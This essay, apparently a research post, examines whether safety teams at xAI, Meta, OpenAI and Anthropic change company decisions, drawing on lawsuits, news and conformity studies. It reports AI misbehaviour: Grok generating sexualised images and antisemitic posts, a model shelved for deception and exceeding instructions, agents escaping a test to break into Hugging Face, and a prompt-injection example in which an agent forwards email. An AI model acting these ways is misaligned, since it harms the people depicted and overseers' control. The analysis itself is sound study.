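People at xAI and X had reason to worry about sexual images long before the images became a scandal. xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to make it. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that this had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked with the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

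Musk was pressing for people to use Grok more, and he championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long they spend talking to it. Meanwhile, X's safety teams were warning managers about sexual images of children and celebrities. X's filters found images of child abuse mostly by comparing them with a database of known illegal pictures, so they could miss pictures that Grok had just edited, which weren't in any database. The problem was public by June, when a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views.

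On 8 July, Grok attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Fortune (2025), xAI had to remove most of the more offensive posts and promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Musk announced a new model, Grok 4, the next day. A week later, another Fortune article (2025) reported that xAI had published no safety tests for Grok 4 or any earlier version. OpenAI and Google had also released models before their safety reports were ready, but most leading companies had published some safety information.

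### Devin Kim's dismissal

The most detailed account of safety work inside xAI is in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), a lawsuit by the engineer Devin Kim. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), so what follows is Kim's version.

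Kim took the job partly because Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years. Before accepting, he asked to speak to a co-founder and to xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, about how the company handled risk, and the answers satisfied him.

He first worked outside the safety team, where he built the platform that xAI's staff used to collect training data and recruited the company's head of information security. In December 2024 he was promoted to lead a team of his own and began reporting to Jimmy Ba, another co-founder. That month he complained that safety had too few resources, and in January he warned that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed tougher biological tests and more training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions. Ba told him and others that "AI safety is useless", and had earlier said that AI would "kill us all anyway".

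Kim moved to the safety team full-time after the MechaHitler episode. He collected data on catastrophic risks and worked with Hendrycks on a study of whether Grok treated racial groups differently. He concluded that it did, sent a report to the legal department in August, and later presented his findings to Musk. On Friday 12 September he gave Musk an update. He and Hendrycks planned to give the company's leaders a demonstration the following week, but on Monday evening Ba told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting. Hendrycks objected, and Ba had Kim end the call. That night Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back but got no reply. He had been on the safety team for about two months.

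Kim's account of why Ba fired him may be true, but a court would have to decide. The complaint itself suggests that xAI also wanted to stop his shares from vesting. Hendrycks could be an important witness but isn't neutral, since he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had named Kim its president a week before the lawsuit. Kim also filed three days before SpaceX planned to go public, when a lawsuit would get the most attention.

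Kim doesn't blame Musk. The complaint alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, but Ba disregarded him. For example, Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed Grok Code 1 to avoid tests that European rules required, until Musk intervened. Around the end of September, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had broken its own rules, possibly with the same model.

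*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes Ba as the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety efforts. If that and Kim's account are both right, the person in charge of safety at xAI was also the main opponent of safety there, and a new safety hire would have reported to him, directly or indirectly. Kim wasn't protected from his own boss even though he had been there almost from the start, had built tools that much of the company relied on, and could talk to Musk in person.

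### What the safety team produced

Norman Mu, who led xAI's safety team, listed its milestones in a farewell post on X: the first official risk framework, the first model cards, and the first few rounds of safety training. xAI had published no safety tests by mid-July 2025, so the model cards must have come after that.

In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Filters look for conversations about particular steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing its models to decline clearly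 criminal requests, since outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional.

These limits are lenient. If each of 20 rewordings of a forbidden question has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work. A model can lie 49% of the time on MASK and still pass. But people can hold the company to a written limit. Without a safety policy at xAI, Drew could not have reported that the company had broken it.

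The team also made good use of other people's work. xAI identified the critical steps towards a weapon with help from SecureBio, RAND and other outside organisations, and it tests for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users) with a method that Anthropic introduced. Shlegeris hoped that a handful of people inside a company would use outsiders' research in roughly this way. The example also supports the case for joining Anthropic, because xAI used Anthropic's research without anyone having to change employers.

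On 30 December, xAI (2025) replaced the policy with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which it said complied with California's new law. The two limits stayed the same. In both versions xAI promised to add more, but it added none in the four months between them. The August version defined a catastrophe as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The new one uses the law's definition, which requires only a little over fifty deaths or serious injuries. It was probably revised in a hurry, because a footnote and a page number from the August version appear in the middle of a sentence.

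In August, xAI had promised to let employees report breaches of the policy anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. Ba fired Kim less than four weeks later. Kim had complained openly, and mostly about Grok rather than breaches of the policy, so xAI could argue that the promise didn't cover him. But his experience, if he describes it accurately, wouldn't have encouraged other employees to rely on the promise.

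### Three departures and three million images

Three senior safety and model-behaviour staff announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. That month, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

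Musk said he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors. That doesn't directly contradict the estimate, since an image can sexualise a child without nudity. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI restricted image generation to paying users, and X then announced that it would block edits that undressed real people wherever such images were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app. Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

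The departure of the three safety leaders may not have caused the flood of undressed images that followed within a month. Grok had been undressing people in images since the spring, when the safety team was still in place. The immediate cause of the flood seems to have been the decision to put the editing tools into X, and it isn't clear whether any of the three had a say in that. Had they stayed, they might have delayed it, or they might equally have objected and been overruled. It's possible that they left because they had already been overruled, but no one outside the company knows.

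### "A dead org"

Ba left on 10 February 2026, one day after Tony Wu, another co-founder. By then, six of xAI's twelve founders had left. Musk described some of the departures as part of a reorganisation to help the company move faster.

Former employees gave the Verge a different explanation. One said that "Safety is a dead org at xAI", a line that became a heading in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* and was widely repeated. Futurism's *Safety Last* attributes it to the same person who said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, so the two most damning quotations are one anonymous person's opinion. A second former employee told the Verge that many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and its lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

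"Zero safety" was probably not literally true. xAI had published its limits on biology and chemistry questions only six weeks earlier, and presumably hadn't switched off the filters. But a company can keep a filter running after everyone who understood it has left. Kim also says in his complaint that most of the safety team left after his dismissal, which fits the claim that little remained of the organisation.

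Musk answered that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the rest of Musk's answer as saying that safety teams are powerless and fake, and that companies keep them only to reassure outsiders. Mowshowitz noted that Musk didn't address claims that engineers were putting changes straight into the live product.

Musk is partly right. A safety team with no power may well be there for show, and engineers who think safety belongs to another department may stop worrying about it themselves. But some tasks only get done if they are a particular person's job. X's safety teams struggled to find anyone at xAI to take their warnings to, which shouldn't happen at a company where safety is everyone's job. xAI's own policy also calls for "risk owners", named people responsible for particular risks, and around the same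 time xAI was advertising for dedicated safety staff.

Kim and the Verge's sources disagree about Musk. Kim says Musk wants proper testing, while the Verge's sources say he regards safety measures as censorship and pushes for a less restricted model. Both could be true if Musk wants Grok tested for help with anthrax but objects to limits on sexual jokes or political opinions. In the complaint, Kim also says Musk wanted Grok to reject anything he considered "woke", and blames the MechaHitler episode on clumsy instructions meant to achieve that. If Musk does draw this distinction, a safety hire who works on biological weapons might get his support, but one who wants to restrict Grok's political answers probably wouldn't.

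### After the scandal

xAI's recruiting push followed in early 2026. A separate advert, xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, was for a job in Bastrop, Texas, with weekend shifts and possible exposure to pornography and violent threats. That sounds more like running a moderation team than testing a model for dangerous abilities. The post has since closed, so xAI may have filled it.

In May 2026, xAI joined Microsoft and Google in agreeing to give the American government early access to its models. In July, Musk went further and proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and review one another's most advanced models before release (Fortune, 2026). If rivals agreed, xAI would need people able to review their models, and a safety hire could reasonably ask to be one of them.

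SpaceX announced new safeguards when it released Grok 4.7 in September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that the model set records on two benchmarks, one for blocking malicious biology requests and one for blocking malicious hacking requests. This is close to what Kim had asked for fourteen months earlier. Either the recruiting push succeeded or engineers outside the safety team did the work.

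The image problem was harder to fix or had a lower priority. In October the New York City Council held a hearing on SpaceXAI, as xAI was then called. According to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026), the company had missed an earlier hearing and came only after a subpoena. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, showed that Grok could make a sexualised image of her within seconds, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The company's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, replied that its safety team could look into the incident. So the company had some kind of safety team by October, though she didn't say how large it was.

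Kim testified at the same hearing that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, which fits the other counts. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported that he also said the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she hadn't known about his dismissal or his allegations. Menin told reporters she thought Castillo Madrid was lying. A government affairs manager at a large company might not follow employment disputes, but Kim's lawsuit had been public for four months and had made national news.

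Two state attorneys general also sued several of Musk's companies in November over Grok's images, as Scripps News reports in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). New Mexico sued Musk, xAI and SpaceX on 1 December, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026). Its claims are also still only allegations.

New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned that Grok was prone to producing child sexual abuse material. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement doesn't date those warnings. The state wants $5,000 for every wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and evidence of employees' warnings to their managers would presumably help show that a violation was wilful. The fines may be small. The state mentions dozens of images,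 and if 50 each counted as one violation, the total would be $250,000. The state also wants the companies to give up profits, which could cost them far more. A written warning that managers ignore can therefore still matter later, although it doesn't help the children in the images.

### Meta's safety teams

The best-known change to Meta's safety staff came in November 2023, when the company broke up its Responsible AI team. It moved most members to the group building its generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. The team had worked on problems such as bias in Meta's systems, so its breakup is a poor guide to how the company treats people who work on catastrophic risk today.

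The reorganisation at Meta could have helped or hurt the people involved. A safety specialist who sits with the product engineers hears about decisions earlier and may find it easier to get a fix adopted, but now reports to a manager whose main aim is to ship the product and no longer has a department to back them up. How the change turned out isn't public. Musk's idea that safety is everyone's job has much the same strengths and weaknesses.

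Meta restarted its safety work on a small scale. Its first framework for advanced AI, in early 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Later that year, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs to pursue more powerful models. The lab included the alignment and safety group, which had five people, according to the forum post. The fuller framework and the Muse Spark safety report had come out by mid-2026.

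Then in June 2026, Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three of the founders of Virtue AI, a startup that sold security tools for AI systems, along with some of its other staff. All three are leading researchers in AI security. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, Li and Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive at the lab, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who runs Meta's fundamental research group. So all three have a senior executive as their direct manager, which is more than Kim had, though neither executive's main job is safety.

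Because of these hires, a newcomer to Meta would have experienced colleagues with access to senior people, which under the O-ring model should make the newcomer's work more valuable. But Meta evidently has the money to bring in a whole team at once, so it may not need to wait for individual applicants, and a newcomer there is probably easier to replace than one would have guessed from the small numbers of 2025. The hires also had a downside outside Meta, because three founders of Virtue AI, which made tools for any business that wanted to buy them, now work for a single company.

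Meta has had no equivalent of Kim's lawsuit or the Verge's interviews. Its safety staff may be more content than xAI's, or more discreet. The company seems more willing than xAI to answer questions in public. It testified to the New York City Council a week before the SpaceXAI hearing, in the same session as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Catastrophic risk or product security?

"Safety" at either company can mean preventing a catastrophe or protecting the people who use its products. Virtue AI's business was mostly the second kind. Its tools automatically attack a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, then guard the system while it runs. For example, a guardrail might stop an AI agent that reads its user's email from following hidden instructions in a message to forward everything to a thief. That is good product security, but it does nothing directly to stop someone from making a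 biological weapon.

The skills overlap, though. A researcher who can trick an agent into leaking email can probably also trick a model into explaining how to grow a pathogen, and can help the company prevent both. Meta's internal announcement of the hires mentioned both products for billions of people and "increasingly capable agents". How the new hires divide their time between the two problems will depend on Friedman and Fergus.

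The focus of xAI's safety work seems to have shifted. Its 2025 risk framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not sexual images. After such images brought lawsuits, bad publicity and scrutiny from regulators, the company sensibly advertised for people to work on abuse and child safety. The open jobs may therefore have little to do with the risks that made a candidate consider xAI, although the biology and hacking safeguards for Grok 4.7 show that somebody there still works on those risks.

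Kim's case is ambiguous. He had warned about anthrax and bombs, but the project that Ba said wasn't working out was about racial and political bias, so it would be wrong to say he lost his job solely for worrying about biological weapons.

### Did the safety staff cause the improvements?

xAI has improved in several ways since mid-2025, but each time there was also pressure from outside.

| What xAI did | What else was happening |
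|---|---|
| Published its first risk framework, August 2025 | The MechaHitler posts, criticism over missing safety tests, and the new European code |
| Revised the framework, December 2025 | California's law was about to take effect |
| Restricted image editing, January 2026 | Three government investigations |
| Recruited safety staff, early 2026 | The same investigations, and three senior posts to fill |
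| Added biology and hacking safeguards, September 2026 | California's law was in force, and European fines could begin |

This makes it hard to credit only the staff or only the pressure. Bad publicity can persuade a company to publish a risk policy, but someone has to know which biology questions to restrict and how to test whether a model answers them. Without Mu's team, xAI might have published nothing, hired a consultant or written something vaguer. The team probably made more difference to how good the policy was and how soon it appeared than to whether xAI had one.

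The news is also a biased sample, because a safety team's failures are more visible than its successes. Millions of people saw the results when Grok undressed people in images, but if a filter built by three people at xAI stopped someone from learning how to culture a pathogen, possibly nobody outside the company heard of it. A researcher who counted news stories would conclude that the safety team had failed, even if it had prevented something much worse. But the absence of a catastrophe isn't evidence of success, because a catastrophe was unlikely in any one year with or without the team.

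No one can know what xAI would have done in 2025 with no safety staff, or with thirty. Comparing it with Meta doesn't help much, since the companies differ in size, products and owner. The xAI record does show that a team of two to four people could write a policy with limits in it, and that having such a team didn't stop the company from releasing a tool that made millions of sexualised images.

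The record also suggests that a candidate shouldn't count on staying at xAI for long. The safety departures may have less to do with safety than they seem to, because xAI had also lost half its founders, its finance chief and its general counsel. But a short stay would still limit what the candidate could do. The invented example valued the candidate's work at 80 units at xAI and 100 at Anthropic. If those figures assume three years in each job, and the xAI job ends after one, the value of the xAI work falls to about 27 units. The candidate would then have two years to do something useful elsewhere, as Kim is doing, and some of their work at xAI might last after they left. For example, the two limits that xAI set in August 2025 were still in its policy at the end of December, after the people who oversaw safety had announced that they were leaving.

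## How far does success depend on colleagues, seniority and leadership support?

A safety hire at a thinly staffed company often has few colleagues, little rank and no executive who will act on a warning. xAI was short of all three in 2025, so it's hard to tell from its record which shortage mattered most. Studies outside AI have looked at colleagues and rank separately. OpenAI is a useful test of leadership support, because it had many more safety staff than xAI but still lost about half of one important group in 2024.

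Leadership support seems necessary for any safety work that requires the company to give up much. Having even one colleague helps a lot, and seniority helps as long as the company's leaders respect it.

### How much does one ally help?

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described an experiment with 123 American students. Each sat with a group of strangers who were secretly working for Asch, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who judged the lines alone almost never got it wrong. But in 12 of the 18 rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer, and in those rounds the students went along with it 36.8% of the time.

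When one of the helpers gave the right answer, the students yielded only a quarter as often. When Asch took this ally away halfway through, the student's errors jumped if the ally switched to the majority's side and rose less if the ally left the room with an excuse. Students yielded 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, but adding more had little further effect.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the 1950s experiment with 210 people and got a similar result, with an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers reduced it to 25%.

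A similar situation at an AI company might be a launch meeting where seven people think a worrying test result is just noise and the eighth, the only safety hire, thinks it is real. If Asch's results carry over, one colleague who agreed would make the safety hire much more likely to speak up, and a tenth would add little. But test results are rarely as clear as the length of a line, and people who sit in meetings together for years have more to lose than strangers do, so a lone safety hire may find it harder to hold out than Asch's students did. However, about a quarter of the students never gave in, and people who take safety jobs at careless companies may be unusually stubborn.

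Asch measured whether people said what they saw, not whether the majority then listened. The distinction matters at OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned remaining colleagues about groupthink, because the majority's opinions and the company's incentives shape what people there consider reasonable. By Kokotajlo's count, about 16 people were still working on the safety of very advanced AI. That is plenty of allies by Asch's standard, so if those people weren't getting results, they probably lacked something other than allies.

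### How many people does it take to change a company's habits?

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied how a minority can change everyone else's behaviour. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people up and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and they earned money if they both typed the same name for it. Each group soon settled on one name. Then the researchers sent in helpers who always used the same alternative name.

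The helpers made up between about 15% and 35% of a group. The old name survived when they were less than a quarter of the group, but most of the others switched to the new one when they were a quarter or more. The change was abrupt, and in one case a single extra helper made the difference.

*Ten people on the inside* imagines a company with 1,000 researchers. If the same threshold applied there, it would take 250 committed people to change the company's habits. Ten people are 1% of the researchers and one person is 0.1%, both far below the threshold. Even on the broad count, OpenAI's 200 safety staff were only about 5% of its employees in early 2026. No leading AI company seems to have nearly enough safety staff to change its habits this way.

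Smaller groups are more promising because each safety hire makes up a larger share of them. In a launch team of eight, one safety hire is 12.5% of the team and two are 25%. A safety team of ten could put two people in each of five such teams, whereas a person working alone could make up a quarter of only one team of four. By this reasoning, ten people could achieve more than ten times as much as one.

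The 25% figure is only a rough guide. Nobody in the experiment cared which name won, and everyone earned money by agreeing. Delaying a model costs a company money, so the other staff have a reason to resist even when a quarter want the delay. In the researchers' own model, the threshold also rises when people remember more of their past interactions. Centola's helpers couldn't be fired, and the other participants all had equal rank. In a company where one executive decides on releases, it is enough to persuade that executive, and a quarter of the engineers may not be able to change the decision.

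Employees can sometimes overrule a company's leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within days. But his return also suited OpenAI's investors, and safety staff who want to delay a profitable release are unlikely to get that many signatures.

### Do senior risk managers prevent disasters?

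Banks also employ people to stop their colleagues from taking dangerous risks, and the financial crisis gave researchers a way to check the results. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies, which own banks, on the strength and independence of their risk management. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was an executive, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. The score also rose if the board's risk committee met often and included people with banking experience.

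Banks that had scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that these banks' shares fell less, on average, on their worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by smaller losses on such days in the next.

Senior risk managers may not have caused all of this. A cautious board might pay its risk officer well and also avoid risky mortgages, and the bank would then have done well in the crisis even if the officer had done nothing. On the other hand, a bank might hire a powerful risk officer because it plans to take big risks, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks. But this comparison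 can't rule out the effect of a change such as a new, more cautious chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending in the same year.

Who the risk officer reports to may also matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. As with the earlier finding, the reporting line may not have caused the better performance.

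A company can also take rank away. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank outside Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, out of the job in 2007 and collapsed the next year.

These studies are about the most senior risk manager in a company, and few candidates for an AI safety job will be that senior. For most of them, their boss's rank would matter more than their own. AI companies also have no equivalent of a bad loan, which appears in the accounts within a few years and shows that the risk manager was right.

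### Rank at OpenAI

Senior safety staff at OpenAI haven't had secure positions. In July 2024, the company removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models, and moved him to work on AI reasoning. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also stepped down. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI announced neither change publicly, and a spokesperson said it had spread the team's work across several other teams. As with Meta's breakup of its Responsible AI team, spreading out the work could have helped or hurt it.

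KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI fired her, or why xAI dismissed Kim despite his rank and his access to Musk, but both cases show that a senior title doesn't guarantee a job.

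An executive who will settle arguments may help more. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until she left in 2024, often had to decide disputes between the company's safety researchers and its commercial staff. A junior researcher with a good argument could hope to win such a dispute, but this depended on Murati staying at the company.

OpenAI reorganised its safety leadership again in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from the head of safety. Ellul and Yerramilli's index gives credit for strength and independence, and this change might have increased strength but reduced independence. An executive who runs research can order researchers to fix a safety problem, while a separate head of safety might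 only be able to request it, but the same executive also has to get new models finished on time.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

A large team and senior leaders were not enough for OpenAI's Superalignment team to do well. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a well-known alignment researcher. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

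The team apparently never got that computing power. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests, even though these came to much less than 20%. OpenAI told US senators in a letter that year that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping the pledge. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also introduced the pledge alongside the new team, and many people understood that the computing power was for that team.

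The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose it meant a fifth of the company's chips then, and that the company's computing power doubled every year afterward. The same chips would make up 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The 2.5% figure is within the range that Shlegeris and his readers guessed a careless company might give to ten safety researchers with no authority.

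Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Leike said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved their team. Some of its members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of very advanced AI and only about 16 were left by August. He described people "individually giving up", and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what researchers could publish.

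A critic of OpenAI made that count of his former colleagues. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. It had also set up a safety and security committee in May and put Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, on its board in August. Both moves could have helped the safety staff who remained, though someone would still have to accept the committee's recommendations.

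The launch of GPT-4o that May shows more directly how little staff numbers can matter. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that the company squeezed its safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. More testers might have finished the tests faster, but they couldn't have moved the date unless somebody with authority agreed.

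OpenAI had dozens of safety researchers in 2023 and 2024, some of them led by one of the company's founders, but they still struggled to get computing power and time. Many then left. According to people who left, the team lost support before it shrank, which suggests that a large team may not protect a candidate from indifferent leaders.

### The same company in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what people asked it to do without checking back. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that model development should be safe both inside the company and when a model reaches users.

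This is probably the clearest public case of safety work stopping a release. OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model it had already described as state of the art. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought it was negligent to let any private company make such a decision alone.

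It's still unclear how much credit the safety staff deserve. Nobody has said publicly whether Jain had to persuade Altman or whether Altman agreed as soon as he saw the results. OpenAI was also under strong outside pressure after a swarm of its agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Safety staff would presumably have had a harder time stopping a model that pleased every customer but could help a few of them make a weapon.

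Within three days of that announcement, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, the testing organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job.

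Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but Chan reported that it gave no more specific reason.

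Either side could be right. Safety researchers can mishandle secrets like anyone else, and OpenAI had fired people over alleged leaks before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that those fired in 2024 included Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had previously spent time on one. But a company can also enforce its rules more strictly against people who annoy it. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which would be harmful whoever was right about the leaks.

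David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). The cancelled launch supports OpenAI's claim that it slows down, and Robinson saw the company's daily habits more closely than any outsider.

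OpenAI's leaders have a mixed record of supporting safety. In the same week, they accepted a costly recommendation about a model and got rid of people whose work involved sharing information with outsiders. The first decision could reasonably encourage a candidate who does dangerous-capability tests, but someone whose work depends on talking to evaluators or rival companies has more reason to worry about the second.

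### Does Anthropic turn safety work into decisions?

Anthropic should be a good place to test the opposite claim, that many safety staff and sympathetic leaders together produce safer decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers criticism from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy for an advocacy group. Amodei lists decisions from the past year that cost the company money, including delaying a model called Mythos, using strict filters against biological weapons, and not selling to companies based in China.

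Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic made this change in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models get more powerful. Calvin also criticised it for telling Congress in a letter that break-ins by its models were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Amodei defended the policy change because it gave the company flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's sacrifices were real but that, in several cases, other legitimate considerations had left it little choice.

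Even if Amodei is right about every item, the list doesn't show what difference the safety staff made. Leaders who already worry about biological weapons might order strict filters whether they have 40 safety researchers or 41. Safety staff are still needed to build the filters and test whether they work. But the problem is the same as with the cautious banks, whose leaders might have caused both the strong risk department and the low risk.

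There is better evidence that Anthropic's large staff lets it do work that a handful of people couldn't. In 2025 it published a trial report on whether its own models might sabotage people's work. *Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* explains that the company published two reviews with the trial report, one by METR and one by a second internal team, which a company with three safety staff wouldn't have. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes up around 60 pages and defends eight claims about why its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

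Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

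The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without removing anything, which counts in favour of Anthropic's leaders. The company was less open the following month, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

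METR also reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of AI that does AI research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such thresholds are supposed to turn a test result into a decision, so it matters if a company and an outside reviewer can't agree on whether a model has reached one.

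Anthropic has also reported several lapses of its own. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August report describes agents that had access to sensitive resources but ran without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A smaller team might never have noticed these mistakes, and a less candid company wouldn't have published them, but Anthropic's large safety staff didn't prevent them.

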